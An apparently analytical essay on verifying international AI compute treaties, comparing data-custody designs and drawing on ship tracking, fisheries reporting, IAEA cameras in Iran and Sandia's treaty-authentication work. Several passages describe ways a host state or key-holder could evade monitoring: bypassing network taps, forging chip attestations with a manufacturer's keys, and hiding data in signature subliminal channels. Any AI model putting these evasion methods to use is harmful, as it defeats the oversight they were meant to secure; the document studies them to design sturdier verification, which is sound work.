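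Random selection should also help avoid alerting the operator to an investigation. The operator sees every challenge because it has to fetch the data, but a random challenge reveals nothing about what the verifier suspects. If the verifier instead acts on a whistleblower's tip and asks for all the records from one night in March, the operator learns a lot about the verifier's suspicions.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the checking room. With such a proof, the operator could show that a record meets an agreed condition without revealing the record to anyone else's computer. At present, these proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the draft, such proofs are a second option for when they mature.

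### Where the checking computers should stand

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes checking the data outside the monitored data centre, in a neutral one that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. The monitored chips, or devices on their network, would produce commitments as in the low-trust system. The host state would then submit the real data to the neutral centre, presumably in encrypted form. Computers there would confirm that the data match the commitments and run the agreed tests, without giving either party access to the data.

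The neutral centre could also protect the verifier's secrets. A verifier might want to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but if the host state saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to pass. In the Oxford scheme, the verifier could submit secret tests and the host state a secret model, and both would see only the results.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that isolates a computation so that even the machine's owner cannot see it. This could spread quickly because the chips are already in use. But it depends on the chip maker, and the low-trust draft doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". The other way uses new devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think that focused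 work might get devices of this general kind running within several months, whereas new mechanisms built into the chips would take several years. They admit that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network scheme would be at scale.

Baker and colleagues propose a middle position, in which network taps and power sensors would feed "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The clusters would rerun some of the declared work and check that the total adds up. They would likely be separate from the monitored machines, so some confidential data would have to travel at least a short distance.

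Their plan differs from the others in using six layers of verification instead of relying on one stream of data: security features on the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone once it is fully built. Using several together would limit the damage that any one custodian could do, because if an operator destroyed the tap records, its own engineers could still report the violation. But the plan was published as a working paper by the research organisation RAND, before formal peer review, and according to the paper, a violator could likely get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

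Choosing between a shared centre and a checking room on each site involves a trade-off. Suppose that a treaty covers 50 data centres. If each had its own room, no confidential data would travel, but hardware that the host state distrusts would handle its secrets in 50 different places. A shared centre would let the parties concentrate their guards and engineers on a single building, but everyone would have to send their secrets there. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* prefers a room on each site but lists the shared centre as an open question, so the two camps are closer than the ban on encrypted exports suggests. Harack and colleagues say that research is still needed on a roadmap to a neutral centre that could keep such data safe from everyone.

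### The case for and against each route

A central store lets an inspectorate compare records from different countries, which checks at separate sites cannot do. Only somebody who has all the lists will notice if a factory in Taiwan ships a chip that never appears in any state's register, or if the same serial number appears in both Malaysia and Brazil. A central store also lets the inspectorate work without asking the suspect for its data each time. Central storage is feasible on a large scale. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, which together yield over a million pieces of encrypted data.

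The strongest objection to a single archive is theft, because spies could get secrets from 50 countries by breaking into one place. The MIRI draft increases the danger because it also authorises sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against hardware used to pursue superintelligence. A register with the address of every large cluster could serve as a list of targets, and the treaty would give it to the two states best able to act on it. Scher and colleagues could reply that much of this is no secret, since they think intelligence agencies can probably already find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. That is a fair point about large sites, but it does not cover smaller ones or the details of how the chips are connected.

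On-site checking largely avoids this danger, since a thief who broke into the verifier's archive would find mostly fingerprints. But it depends on physical access. Under the low-trust system, somebody has to monitor continuously who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, whether the tap cables are still in place and whether the servers are leaking radio signals. Inspectors also have to examine the optical parts from time to time. Without these checks, an operator could run a cable around the taps, and the fingerprints would be accurate but omit the traffic sent through that cable.

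The MIRI draft has the same dependence for now. Scher and colleagues expect trustworthy remote monitoring to take two to five more years to develop, and expect that until then inspectors will have to be on site or the chips will have to be off. If the host state expels the inspectors, an inspectorate with a central store still has two years of readings and can work out roughly how far a secret training run had got. An inspectorate that relied on on-site checking has only two years of fingerprints, which are useless without the data behind them.

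The low-trust draft partly answers this by assuming that violators want to stay hidden. A state cheating in secret would not expel the inspectors, because that would expose the cheating. I think that assumption is reasonable for a state that wants to remain in the treaty.

It fails when a state has decided to leave the treaty, because that state no longer minds being caught and may be only months from finishing a dangerous model.

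These objections are stronger for some records than for others. The register has to leave the host state, because nobody can guard a building without knowing where it is. Raw network traffic is the most sensitive record and the one best kept in the country. Power readings fall in between, and would be useful to have if the host state expelled inspectors. A treaty could therefore store some compliance data centrally and have the rest checked on site.

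All the designs aim to show inspectors as little confidential content as possible, but they are not independent of one another. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI draft and the Oxford report, Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the six-layer paper, and Scher and Mauricio Baker both commented on the low-trust draft. No one has tested a complete version of any of these designs between rival states.

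In the table, "no rule" means that the text is silent, which is different from a decision to leave the matter to states.

| Design | Where the record arises | Place of storage or checking | Who can read it | What leaves the site | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: chip registers | Each state compiles its own | Technical body, with copies in the US and China | Those three; other states at the Council's discretion | The whole register | No rule on keys or retention |
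| Scher and colleagues: usage data | Cameras, sensors, chips and inspectors on site | No rule on storage | The US and China see all that the technical body receives | No general rule; inspectors at training runs may not remove data | No rule on keys or retention; annexes unwritten |
| Baker and colleagues | Chips, network taps and sensors | Checking in trusted clusters that both sides secure | Confidential analysis limits what people see | Findings, plus data for analysis if the cluster stands elsewhere | Vetted taps, sensors and clusters need more research |
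| Harack and colleagues | Chips or network devices in the host state's data centre | Checking in a neutral, jointly secured data centre | Neither party; both see the results | Commitments, and data for the neutral centre | How to build a centre that is safe from everyone |
| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | Network taps on site | Operator keeps the data; both sides keep the fingerprints | The operator, and the checking computers on site | Fingerprints and agreed results | Where the verifier sits; whether sites could share a checking room |

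## What happens when a national authority stands between the device and the inspectorate?

Some governments may accept chip monitoring only if the reports go first to one of their own agencies, which then passes them on. The MIRI draft already takes this approach to chip registers, which each state compiles for itself, and states already track merchant ships and many fishing vessels through national authorities. The agency could delay a report for a month, leave out unfavorable ones, or refuse to release any until its government got something in return. From 2021, Iran withheld the recordings made by the IAEA's own cameras.

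### How a ship's position reaches another government

Merchant ships report their positions under an amendment to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, runs the treaty. IMO's *Resolution MSC.202(81)* (2006), the amendment, requires passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage and mobile drilling units on international voyages to automatically send their identity, their position and the time.

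Suppose a tanker flying Liberia's flag is on its way to Mumbai and passes Sri Lanka. Under the system's performance standards, IMO's *Resolution MSC.263(84)/Rev.1* (2022), its reports travel like this:

1. Every six hours, equipment on the tanker sends a report without any action by the crew. A government entitled to the data can ask for reports as often as every 15 minutes, or for an immediate position.
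2. A service company adds the ship's name and identity number, and the times at which it received the report and sent it on.
3. The report arrives at the data centre that Liberia has chosen. The tanker should report to no other centre. This one stores the report and adds its own time of receipt.
4. The centre checks the position against a distribution plan that the IMO maintains. The plan lists the waters that each government may monitor and any restrictions on who receives what.
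5. If Sri Lanka is entitled to the report and has asked for it, Liberia's centre sends a copy to an international exchange, which forwards it to the centre that serves Sri Lanka.

The whole journey should take no more than 15 minutes. If a report is late, an auditor can use the times added along the way to see where it was held up, provided the companies and centres recorded them honestly.

Only the exchange handles traffic between all the centres, and under the standards it should not be able to view or archive ships' positions. It keeps a journal of message headers for billing and audits, and each government can see only the entries about data that it requested and received. The European Maritime Safety Agency, an EU body, has operated the exchange since 18 October 2011, and EMSA (2011) compared it to a switchboard. A government that distrusts the EU can still use the exchange, because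 a spy who copied the journal would learn about the message traffic but not where any ship was.

This is a good way to connect rival governments, but an inspectorate built like the exchange couldn't inspect anything, because it could only count the messages between Washington and Beijing, not read them.

The IMO's standards also call for an international data centre, which would collect reports for governments that had no centre of their own. It would have been the closest equivalent to an inspectorate's own archive. But the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which audits the system, notes in *Operational impact of maximum LRIT periodic information exchange* (2026) that the provisions for it were later removed from the technical specifications. The IMO's *Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT)* page now describes only national, regional and cooperative centres. There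 are 71 of them, and according to IMSO's *Statistical Basis for the Generalisation of LRIT Sample Traffic Data* (2026), the ten largest account for about 81% of the 39,517 ships. So even without a central archive, a thief who broke into those ten centres would get the reports from most of the ships.

### Who may ask, and who may refuse

Liberia may see the tanker's position wherever it goes. India may see it because the tanker has announced it will enter an Indian port. Sri Lanka may see it while the tanker is within 1,000 nautical miles (1,852 kilometres) of its coast, even though the tanker isn't going there. Search and rescue services may also have the data, free of charge, when people are in distress.

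Under the amendment, a flag state may decide at any time, "to meet security or other concerns", that coastal states will not receive data about its ships. It does not have to prove the concern. It may also withhold the data from particular governments only, so Liberia could deny Sri Lanka data about its ships while still allowing the Maldives to receive it.

However, the flag state must report any refusal to the IMO, which informs every other party, and the distribution plan records who has refused whom and from what date. The right of refusal also covers only the coastal state's claim, so Liberia could not use it to hide the tanker from India, where the ship is about to dock, or from a rescue service.

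Another rule prevents a government from refusing after the fact. A data centre should handle a request for an archived position under the version of the plan that was in force when the position first arrived. If Liberia cuts off Sri Lanka on 1 June, Sri Lanka can still request the May positions it was entitled to. Data centres should keep reports for at least a year, or until the IMO accepts the year's audit if that is later, and should answer even requests for older records within five days. An AI treaty that allowed refusals would badly need a similar rule, since a government would be most tempted to refuse just after an inspector noticed something odd.

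The ship's master can also stop the reports if they would endanger the ship, but only for the shortest time possible. The master must log the reasons and tell the flag state, but need not tell Sri Lanka. The data centre is supposed to tell both the flag state and the governments receiving the data when reports stop, so Sri Lanka should learn that they have stopped. But it might not learn whether the cause was pirates, a broken antenna or a crew trying to hide something.

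A chip-reporting system would not work if its treaty copied one limit from the rules for ships. A coastal state has no right to reports from a ship that is inside its flag state's territorial sea, or in waters landward of another state's coastal baseline, such as a harbour. Ships spend much of their time outside those areas, but an AI chip spends nearly all of its life in a building on its host state's territory, so under an equivalent rule foreign governments would almost never have a right to its reports.

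The texts don't record which states, if any, would have stayed out without these protections. The amendment opens by reserving states' existing rights and jurisdiction, and the flag state's veto looks like the sort of clause that wins reluctant votes. The system now covers 135 flag states, so the terms were at least acceptable to most of the world's shipping nations.

### Rights that governments don't use

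Few governments take all the data they could have. To receive reports as a coastal state, a government has to place a standing order for an area of sea. IMSO found that very few had done so for their full 1,000-mile zone, and that most took data only about ships flying their own flag. In 2025 the exchange handled about 13.5 million periodic messages under standing orders. That was about 6% of the roughly 214 million that IMSO estimates it would have handled if every government had asked for everything.

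Technical limits don't explain this. In IMSO's *Circular Letter No. 57* (2026), the full traffic comes to 6.8 messages a second, well below the required capacity of 100. The exchange would handle about 500 gigabytes a year, and IMSO estimates that storing twice that much would cost about $50 a year.

Price may be part of the explanation, because governments have to pay for the data they request. An IMO committee has approved draft amendments that would give coastal states the data free, according to the *NCSR 13 Summary Report* (2026) by Bureau Veritas, a ship classification company. If the committee adopts the amendments, they should take effect in 2032, about 24 years after the original rule.

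An inspectorate that had to request each batch of chip data and pay the national authority for it could easily end up like these coastal states, with broad rights but little data. A treaty would do better to have the reports arrive by default and make refusal the step that takes effort.

### A third of the reports are missing

IMSO has unusually good figures on missing reports. For its 2026 study, it took 30 days of records from each data centre and counted the routine six-hourly reports. At four reports a day, the 39,517 ships should have sent 4,742,040, but the records contained 3,042,131, or 64.2% of the expected number.

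Some of the silence was legitimate, because a ship in dry dock may report once a day or not at all. Equipment and connections also fail, and some crews or operators break the rules. IMSO gives all three explanations but no figure for each, so the study doesn't show how much of the missing third was due to rule-breaking.

IMSO also cites an earlier finding that about 36% of ships had at least one gap of 24 hours or more in a 30-day period, and takes this as confirmation of the 35.8% shortfall. But the first figure is a share of ships, and the second is a share of expected reports. For the ships with long gaps to account for the whole shortfall, nearly all of them would have to have sent nothing all month. Many other ships probably missed occasional reports. IMSO's count may also have inflated the shortfall, because it left out reports sent more often than every six hours. A ship told to report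 hourly could therefore appear to have sent nothing when it was sending more than usual.

AI chips should report much more reliably than this, because they sit in buildings with backup power and several network connections and aren't exposed to storms at sea. But a chip inspectorate could tolerate far less missing data. If 35.8% of a month's record were missing from a data centre with 10,000 chips, nearly 2.6 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for. Permission to stop reporting during repairs would also be a loophole, unless someone outside the host state could confirm that the chips were switched off.

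Reports also arrive late and in bunches. When a data centre or a satellite link goes down, the equipment may store messages and release them all at once. IMSO saw rare bursts of up to 292 messages a second. A genuine outage does little harm if the messages eventually arrive, but data centres have no formal duty to resend a message that failed to get through, while the exchange must try up to three times within 12 minutes.

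### What the auditor can find

IMSO audits the exchange and all 71 data centres every year. According to IMSO's *Audit of the LRIT* page, each centre gets its results immediately. The reports then go to an IMO sub-committee, and major findings also go to the system's governance body. IMSO must check that governments receive only data that they have requested and are entitled to. This protects the government that asked for the data, and it also protects the ship's owner against snooping.

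This kind of audit is useful because the body that checks the custodians doesn't run the system or take part in the disputes that the data might settle. The proposals for AI treaties include nothing quite like it.

The auditor, IMSO, still depends on the data centres it audits, because each one supplies its own 30-day sample. If a centre deleted a tanker's reports before handing over the sample, IMSO would see a gap that looked like the result of a faulty antenna. If a deleted report had been sent abroad, the matching header in the exchange's journal might reveal the deletion. If no other government had asked for the report, the only other trace might be at the service company that handled it, and the data centre's own government chooses which company to recognise. The sample would also be a poor check if the centre knew in advance which month it would cover.

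Bureau Veritas reports that IMSO found the system generally compliant, but that some audits were incomplete, some contact details were out of date, and some of the sea areas in the distribution plan were invalid. Somebody had also sent a data centre fake emails that appeared to come from IMSO. A chip inspectorate should expect similar emails, since posing as the auditor and asking for a sample of records is an easy way to steal them.

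### Fishing boats that report to two places

Ship tracking is mostly built on the assumption that the flag state will cooperate. Liberia, for example, has little reason to hide a tanker from a rescue service. Fisheries bodies can't assume cooperation, because a state may profit from its own fleet's illegal catch, much as a host state might profit from a secret training run.

CCAMLR, the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica, receives vessels' position reports through their flag states by default. Each vessel reports to its own government's monitoring centre, which forwards the reports to CCAMLR's secretariat. A flag state can choose to have its vessels report to both in parallel. The main argument for the national route is that a vessel on the high seas is under its flag state's jurisdiction, so that state should monitor it and punish any violations. Governments also worry about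 confidentiality, because a vessel's track reveals the best fishing grounds.

The tuna commission for the western and central Pacific (WCPFC) took the opposite approach. Its founding convention provides for vessels on the high seas to report their positions directly to the commission, and to the flag state at the same time if it wants them. The flag state keeps its jurisdiction but doesn't decide what the commission sees or when.

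A crew can switch off a transmitter or tamper with it under either system, so direct reporting doesn't guarantee that the data are true. It does make it easier to trace a missing report. When a report sent through the flag state goes missing, the secretariat can't tell whether the crew or the government was responsible. Under direct reporting, if only the flag state or only the commission has a report, the two can compare copies and find out where it went missing.

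### The recordings that stayed in Iran

The IAEA had its own cameras in Iran but lost control of what they recorded. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted monitoring well beyond its basic obligations, including at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped applying these extra measures on 23 February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal and began restoring sanctions.

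Two days earlier, the IAEA had negotiated a stopgap under which its cameras would go on recording for up to three months, but Iran would keep the recordings. Iranian officials said they would hand the recordings over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise erase them. The two sides later extended the arrangement to 24 June. In September 2021 they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the full storage media, which stayed in Iran under joint seals.

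This arrangement proved fragile at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, Iran. After an attack there in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran took down the workshop's four cameras. When inspectors saw the cameras that September, one was wrecked and its storage medium was missing, and the IAEA had no other copy of the data.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record, about how many centrifuges and key components Iran had made and now held, and about its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Even if Iran had later handed over every recording from the first 16 months, there would have been no recordings from the period after it removed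 the cameras.

The stopgap was defensible, because the alternative in February 2021 was probably no recordings at all. If the talks on sanctions had succeeded, the IAEA might have filled in the missing months. Iran gained leverage that grew with each month of footage. The arrangement suited both sides while a deal seemed close, but it left the IAEA with very little once a deal no longer did.

A fingerprint of each recording (a hash commitment) would have let the agency detect an edited tape, but the agency still could not have counted centrifuges until Iran handed over the tapes.

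### How far chips resemble ships and centrifuges

A coastal radar or a satellite may still detect a tanker that has stopped reporting, and the tanker must eventually enter a port. There is no similar way to check on a chip inside a data centre, so an inspectorate would depend more on the reports than Sri Lanka does, and a host state that filtered them would have less reason to fear discovery.

After a gap in reporting, chips would be easier to count than centrifuges. Iran made its centrifuges at home, so when the cameras stopped, the IAEA had no foreign factory to ask for sales figures. If a government withheld its chip register for a year, an inspectorate could use shipping and sales records from TSMC and its customers to estimate how many chips had arrived. It would have much more trouble finding out what the chips had been used for that year, because a training run leaves behind a model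 that fits on a few disks and can be copied anywhere.

Delay also matters more for chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's upper limit on training runs in a little over a day, if it ran as efficiently as the sixteen chips that would take two years to reach it. If a national authority held back reports for 30 days, a run could reach about 25 times the limit before the inspectorate knew it had started. IMO's 15-minute target would be fast enough for a treaty of this kind, but monthly delivery would not.

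Pings can't usefully go through an intermediary. If the inspectorate's ping has to pass through a ministry's computers, the added delay widens the circle of possible locations. If the ministry sends the ping and forwards only the result, the inspectorate has to trust the ministry's clock. The servers that ping the chips therefore need a direct connection to them, even if the host state gets a copy of every result.

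### Sending each report to both

The Pacific tuna commission's solution would work for much of the other data. Each chip, or the device attached to it, would send the same signed report to the national authority and to the inspectorate. The host state would give up only the power to choose what the inspectorate sees. It would still receive all the information, and could investigate a problem on its own territory before anyone accused it.

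If the device also numbered its reports, the inspectorate could tell when any were missing. For example, if it receives numbers 4,101, 4,102 and 4,105 from a chip in Malaysia, it knows that two reports are missing and asks the Malaysian authority for its copies. If the authority has them, the fault was probably in the inspectorate's own connection, and the signatures show that nobody has altered the copies. If neither side has them, the inspectors look at the data centre's network. If reports reached the inspectorate only through the authority, numbering would still reveal the gap, but Malaysia would hold the only copies and could say that the missing reports had never arrived.

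Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The ship-tracking exchange could carry 16 times its present traffic for very little money, and location and attestation reports are short messages like the ones it carries. Raw network traffic is too bulky and too secret to share this way, so under a treaty, both sides might receive only fingerprints of the traffic, as in the low-trust draft.

The host state would still control the building and the cables, so it could end the monitoring by stopping both copies of the reports at once, as Iran did when it took down the cameras. But the inspectorate would have every report up to that day, and would know within minutes that something had changed. When Iran removed the cameras, the IAEA knew immediately but still lacked the footage from the previous 16 months.

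Some states will refuse direct reporting anyway. They may say, with some justification, that an inspectorate's archive could leak to a rival's intelligence service. If the only alternative to a national intermediary is no treaty, the ship-tracking rules suggest four ways to limit the damage. The national authority would have to deliver reports within minutes, every refusal would be announced to all parties, a refusal would not apply to older records, and an outside auditor would check the authority every year. A chip treaty would also need an automatic consequence, which ship tracking lacks. If reports from a declared data centre were still missing after, say, 24 hours, the host state could be required to let inspectors in or switch off the chips until the reports resumed.

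## Who should hold the keys that sign and unlock the data?

If every chip sends the same signed report to its host state and to the inspectorate, neither can withhold it from the other. But whoever holds the signing key can still forge a report that passes every check. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on this problem for arms treaty monitoring, and much of their solution would also work for chips.

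### A sensor that neither side trusts

Suppose the United States had put a seismometer on Soviet territory to detect underground nuclear tests. The United States, as monitor, would have wanted proof that the data came from its own sensor and that nobody had altered them, because the Soviet Union, as host, could have replaced the tremor from a test with ordinary ground noise. The Soviet Union would have wanted to read everything the sensor sent, in case it was also reporting on a nearby air base. If the two had disagreed about a suspicious tremor, other governments would have needed a way to tell who was lying. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) describes the same conflict between a host that wants no secrets to leak and an inspector who wants a true measurement.

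In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Sandia's Gustavus Simmons explains why a secret key shared by the monitor and its sensor is not enough. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. If the monitor decrypts the message and finds the pattern, the message is almost certainly genuine. If the pattern is 16 zeros after a 48-bit reading, a host that sends random data has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this check.

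The host can't read the encrypted messages to check them for secrets. If the monitor gives the host the key beforehand, the host can encrypt forgeries. If the monitor hands over the key afterwards, the host can check each message, but only once any secrets in it have left the country.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem, because the key that checks a message can't forge one. The sensor sends signed data in readable form, and the host checks each message before letting it out.

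A dispute would still be hard to settle because the monitor built the sensor and may have kept a copy of its private key. The host could claim that the monitor had forged the evidence of a test. Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposes chaining together authentication systems from two or more parties. In the seismometer example, each reading might pass through one sealed unit that signs for the United States and another that signs for the Soviet Union. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and a forgery would require all of them to collude. One party also couldn't discredit the record by leaking its own key, because the other signature would still stand.

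Public keys matter even more in a treaty with many members. If 100 governments shared a secret key to check the data, any of them could also forge it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), another Sandia paper, recommends public-key authentication at every critical monitoring station in this sort of treaty.

Simmons called his solution complete, but he assumed that the sensor was measuring the right thing. A signature would not help if the host had packed the seismometer in foam, or if a data centre had connected the inspectorate's power meter to the wrong cable.

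### Messages hidden in signatures

Even readable data can hide a message. In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the plan's messages would have needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could carry a second message that the host could not detect, which he called a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits could identify one silo among 1,000.

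In the simplest version, the sensor secretly has two signing keys, and signatures from both verify under the same public key. The sensor signs with one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host finds a valid signature on an innocent message, while the monitor, which knows both keys, can tell which one the sensor used.

Signatures that involve random numbers leave much more room. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a random number *r* and computes a signature (*x*, *y*) that satisfies

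*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1),

where *m* is the message, *u* is the secret key and *p* is a public prime number. The last part means that only the remainder after division by *p* − 1 counts. Simmons replaced *r* with a hidden message. Anyone who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*, but to everyone else the signature looks normal. The hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

Data hidden in chips' signatures would leak slowly. If each signature had room for 32 hidden bytes and each chip reported every 15 minutes, 10,000 chips could leak about 31 megabytes a day. Leaking a 500-gigabyte model would take around 45 years at that rate, but a password would fit in a single report. The spy would need a copy of the chip's signing key, which a manufacturer might have kept.

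*Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes making the host country an "active warden" that mixes its own random numbers into the exchange. The receiver can still verify who sent the message, but the host's numbers scramble anything hidden in the sender's numbers. The method takes repeated rounds of questions and answers, which is awkward for thousands of chips. An easier option for treaty designers now is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the signer can't hide information in the choice of signature.

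Desmedt also notes that small variations in timing can carry information. The host could prevent this by releasing ordinary reports at fixed intervals. It can't delay ping replies at all without spoiling the measurement, so they should be as short and rigid in format as possible.

### What the IAEA lets its partners see

The IAEA often shares monitoring equipment with a nuclear site's operator, with national authorities or with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Sharing saves money and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement also requires it to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. A chip inspectorate would face similar pressure to use the sensors that data centres already have.

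*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the IAEA's strict conditions for sharing equipment with a partner. The equipment stays under seal, and the partner can't open it without the IAEA present, even if it breaks down. The IAEA must approve and install every software update. The partner may have to wait for the data and might never see some of it.

Partners often ask the IAEA why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust these partners want would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA therefore plans for an adversary with a state's resources, who knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of its enclosure. Tolk and Zendel say that "I don't know" is the only valid answer the IAEA can give when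 asked whether anyone has ever tampered with its data, unless it has taken adequate precautions.

The IAEA also uses encryption to hide data, sometimes from the host. It treats any unencrypted data that leave a sealed enclosure as shared. One reason to hide measurements from an operator is that every measurement has some error. An operator who saw the result before declaring how much nuclear material it had could adjust the declaration to exploit that error. An operator who learned that a seal or sensor had failed could also exploit the gap in monitoring.

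All of this depends on looking after the keys, which can be "the critical weak link", according to *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (2014), by Coram, Hymel and colleagues at Sandia. They warn that even an adversary who can only view messages may undermine an inspectorate's ability to check what an operator declares.

The IAEA and Euratom jointly run monitoring networks at European nuclear sites. *The Security Plan for the joint EURATOM/IAEA Remote Monitoring Network* (Stronkhorst, Levert and colleagues, 2014) reports that these networks are generally separate from the operator's computers. At a growing number of sites, the data go daily to servers in both Luxembourg and Vienna, so the two inspectorates can share equipment while each receives its own data. Remote transmission is spreading because it makes inspections cheaper, but some states still hesitate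 to allow it (Smartt, *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards*).

Under Simmons's approach, the host reads all the data before it leaves, whereas under the IAEA's, the host may never see some of it. A chip treaty could largely satisfy both approaches by requiring operators to declare each job before it starts. Operators could then read the power and network data immediately, because it would be too late to change their declarations to match.

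The host state would check the signed report in readable form, then encrypt it with the inspectorate's public key so that other governments couldn't read it on the way. The host could still block a report at this point, so the monitoring device should keep a sealed copy of each numbered report for inspectors to collect.

The IAEA can also use data from equipment it doesn't trust to check its own data. A chip inspectorate could do the same with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. If Fleet Intelligence showed idle chips while the inspectorate's power meter showed a full load, inspectors would have a good reason to visit.

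### What a manufacturer could forge

Trust in an H100's attestations ultimately depends on Nvidia's root key. Car makers protect firmware similarly, with a root key that authorises other keys to sign updates. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the hardware that holds such keys, warns that an entire fleet's security depends on strict control of the private signing keys.

An inspectorate could not avoid this dependence just by using another company's verifier. Intel offers a service that checks Nvidia GPUs together with the processors that control them (Intel, 2026). It normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, and if that service is unavailable, the customer gets no result. Intel can also use a local verifier, but this still needs Nvidia's reference values for the firmware and has to check with Nvidia whether each certificate is still valid.

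Anyone who controlled Nvidia's keys and services could deceive an inspectorate in several ways:

- They could issue a certificate for a key on an ordinary computer. The computer could then pose as an AI chip in Malaysia after somebody had shipped the real one elsewhere.
- They could sign dishonest firmware and publish reference values to match. A real chip could then report false readings and still pass its attestation check.
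- They could cancel the certificate of an honest chip, which would make its owner look like a cheat, or keep vouching for a key that they knew someone had stolen.

They could not easily change the past if the inspectorate already had last year's reports, or fingerprints of them.

Nvidia would risk its business by doing any of this on its own initiative. But China would have to consider whether the US government might secretly order the company to do it, or steal the keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips whose certificates led back to a Chinese company. Researchers have also broken attestation on deployed hardware, so even an honest manufacturer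 can't guarantee that a valid report is true.

### An inspectorate key and separate devices

As an inexpensive first step, the inspectorate could keep its own list of chips. During installation, an inspector would have each chip sign a challenge and record its public key next to its serial number. The inspectorate would then accept reports only from chips on the list, so a certificate for a nonexistent chip would be useless. The list should contain each chip's permanent identity key, because the H100 derives a different signing key when its firmware changes.

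The list would not protect against dishonest firmware on a real chip. For that, the chip itself would have to refuse any firmware the inspectorate had not approved. Personal computers already come close to this with Secure Boot, a common start-up check. Its top-level key usually comes from the manufacturer, but the owner can replace it, as *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) explains. Below it, another key controls a list of approved signing keys and software, and a list of forbidden ones.

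A PC will run software signed by any key on its approved list. If an inspectorate's key were added to such a list on an AI chip, Nvidia could still approve firmware without the inspectorate. A chip under a treaty would therefore need to require both signatures. Nvidia would probably have to make this change itself, since chips with secure start-up accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect such updates to need substantial help from the chip's designers.

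An inspectorate could instead attach its own devices, with keys that Nvidia never handles. Sandia has built a similar system for nuclear sites, called the Enhanced Data Authentication System. It taps the signal from an operator's instrument, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends inspectors an exact, authenticated copy without interfering with the operator's work. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) reports a field test at Springfields in the United Kingdom. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a network tap, or a power meter on the cable that feeds a rack of GPUs.

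Separate devices would let an inspectorate monitor chips whose manufacturer refused to help, including older ones. But a host state could tamper with the connection between the device and the chip. Tolk and Zendel propose putting sensors and cables inside enclosures that reveal tampering. They also warn that adding authentication to finished equipment has proven expensive and may be impossible, so the inspectorate should take part in the design early.

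The inspectorate's own root key would also be a tempting target, because a thief could use it to fake any of these devices. Simmons's two signatures would help here too. If the host state's device and the inspectorate's device both had to sign each reading, the thief would need keys from both.

### Who approves a firmware update

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" next to or inside the AI chip would monitor the chip's activity and check it against agreed rules. It could report whether the chip had complied without revealing the model or the data. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the chip from tampering. The design would be open source, so anyone could examine it.

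A flexHEG inside the chip would be the most secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with one built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier AI development. Adding the processor to existing hardware, perhaps in place of the network card, would be faster.

The rules would be in software, so whoever could change the software could change the rules. Under Petrie and Aarne's design, an update would work only if enough stakeholders, chosen in advance, had authorised it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for treaties, the factory would load the public keys of several major states or blocs into each processor. All of these states or blocs would have to sign each update, which would expire after, for example, three months. A state could then not avoid a new rule by keeping old firmware.

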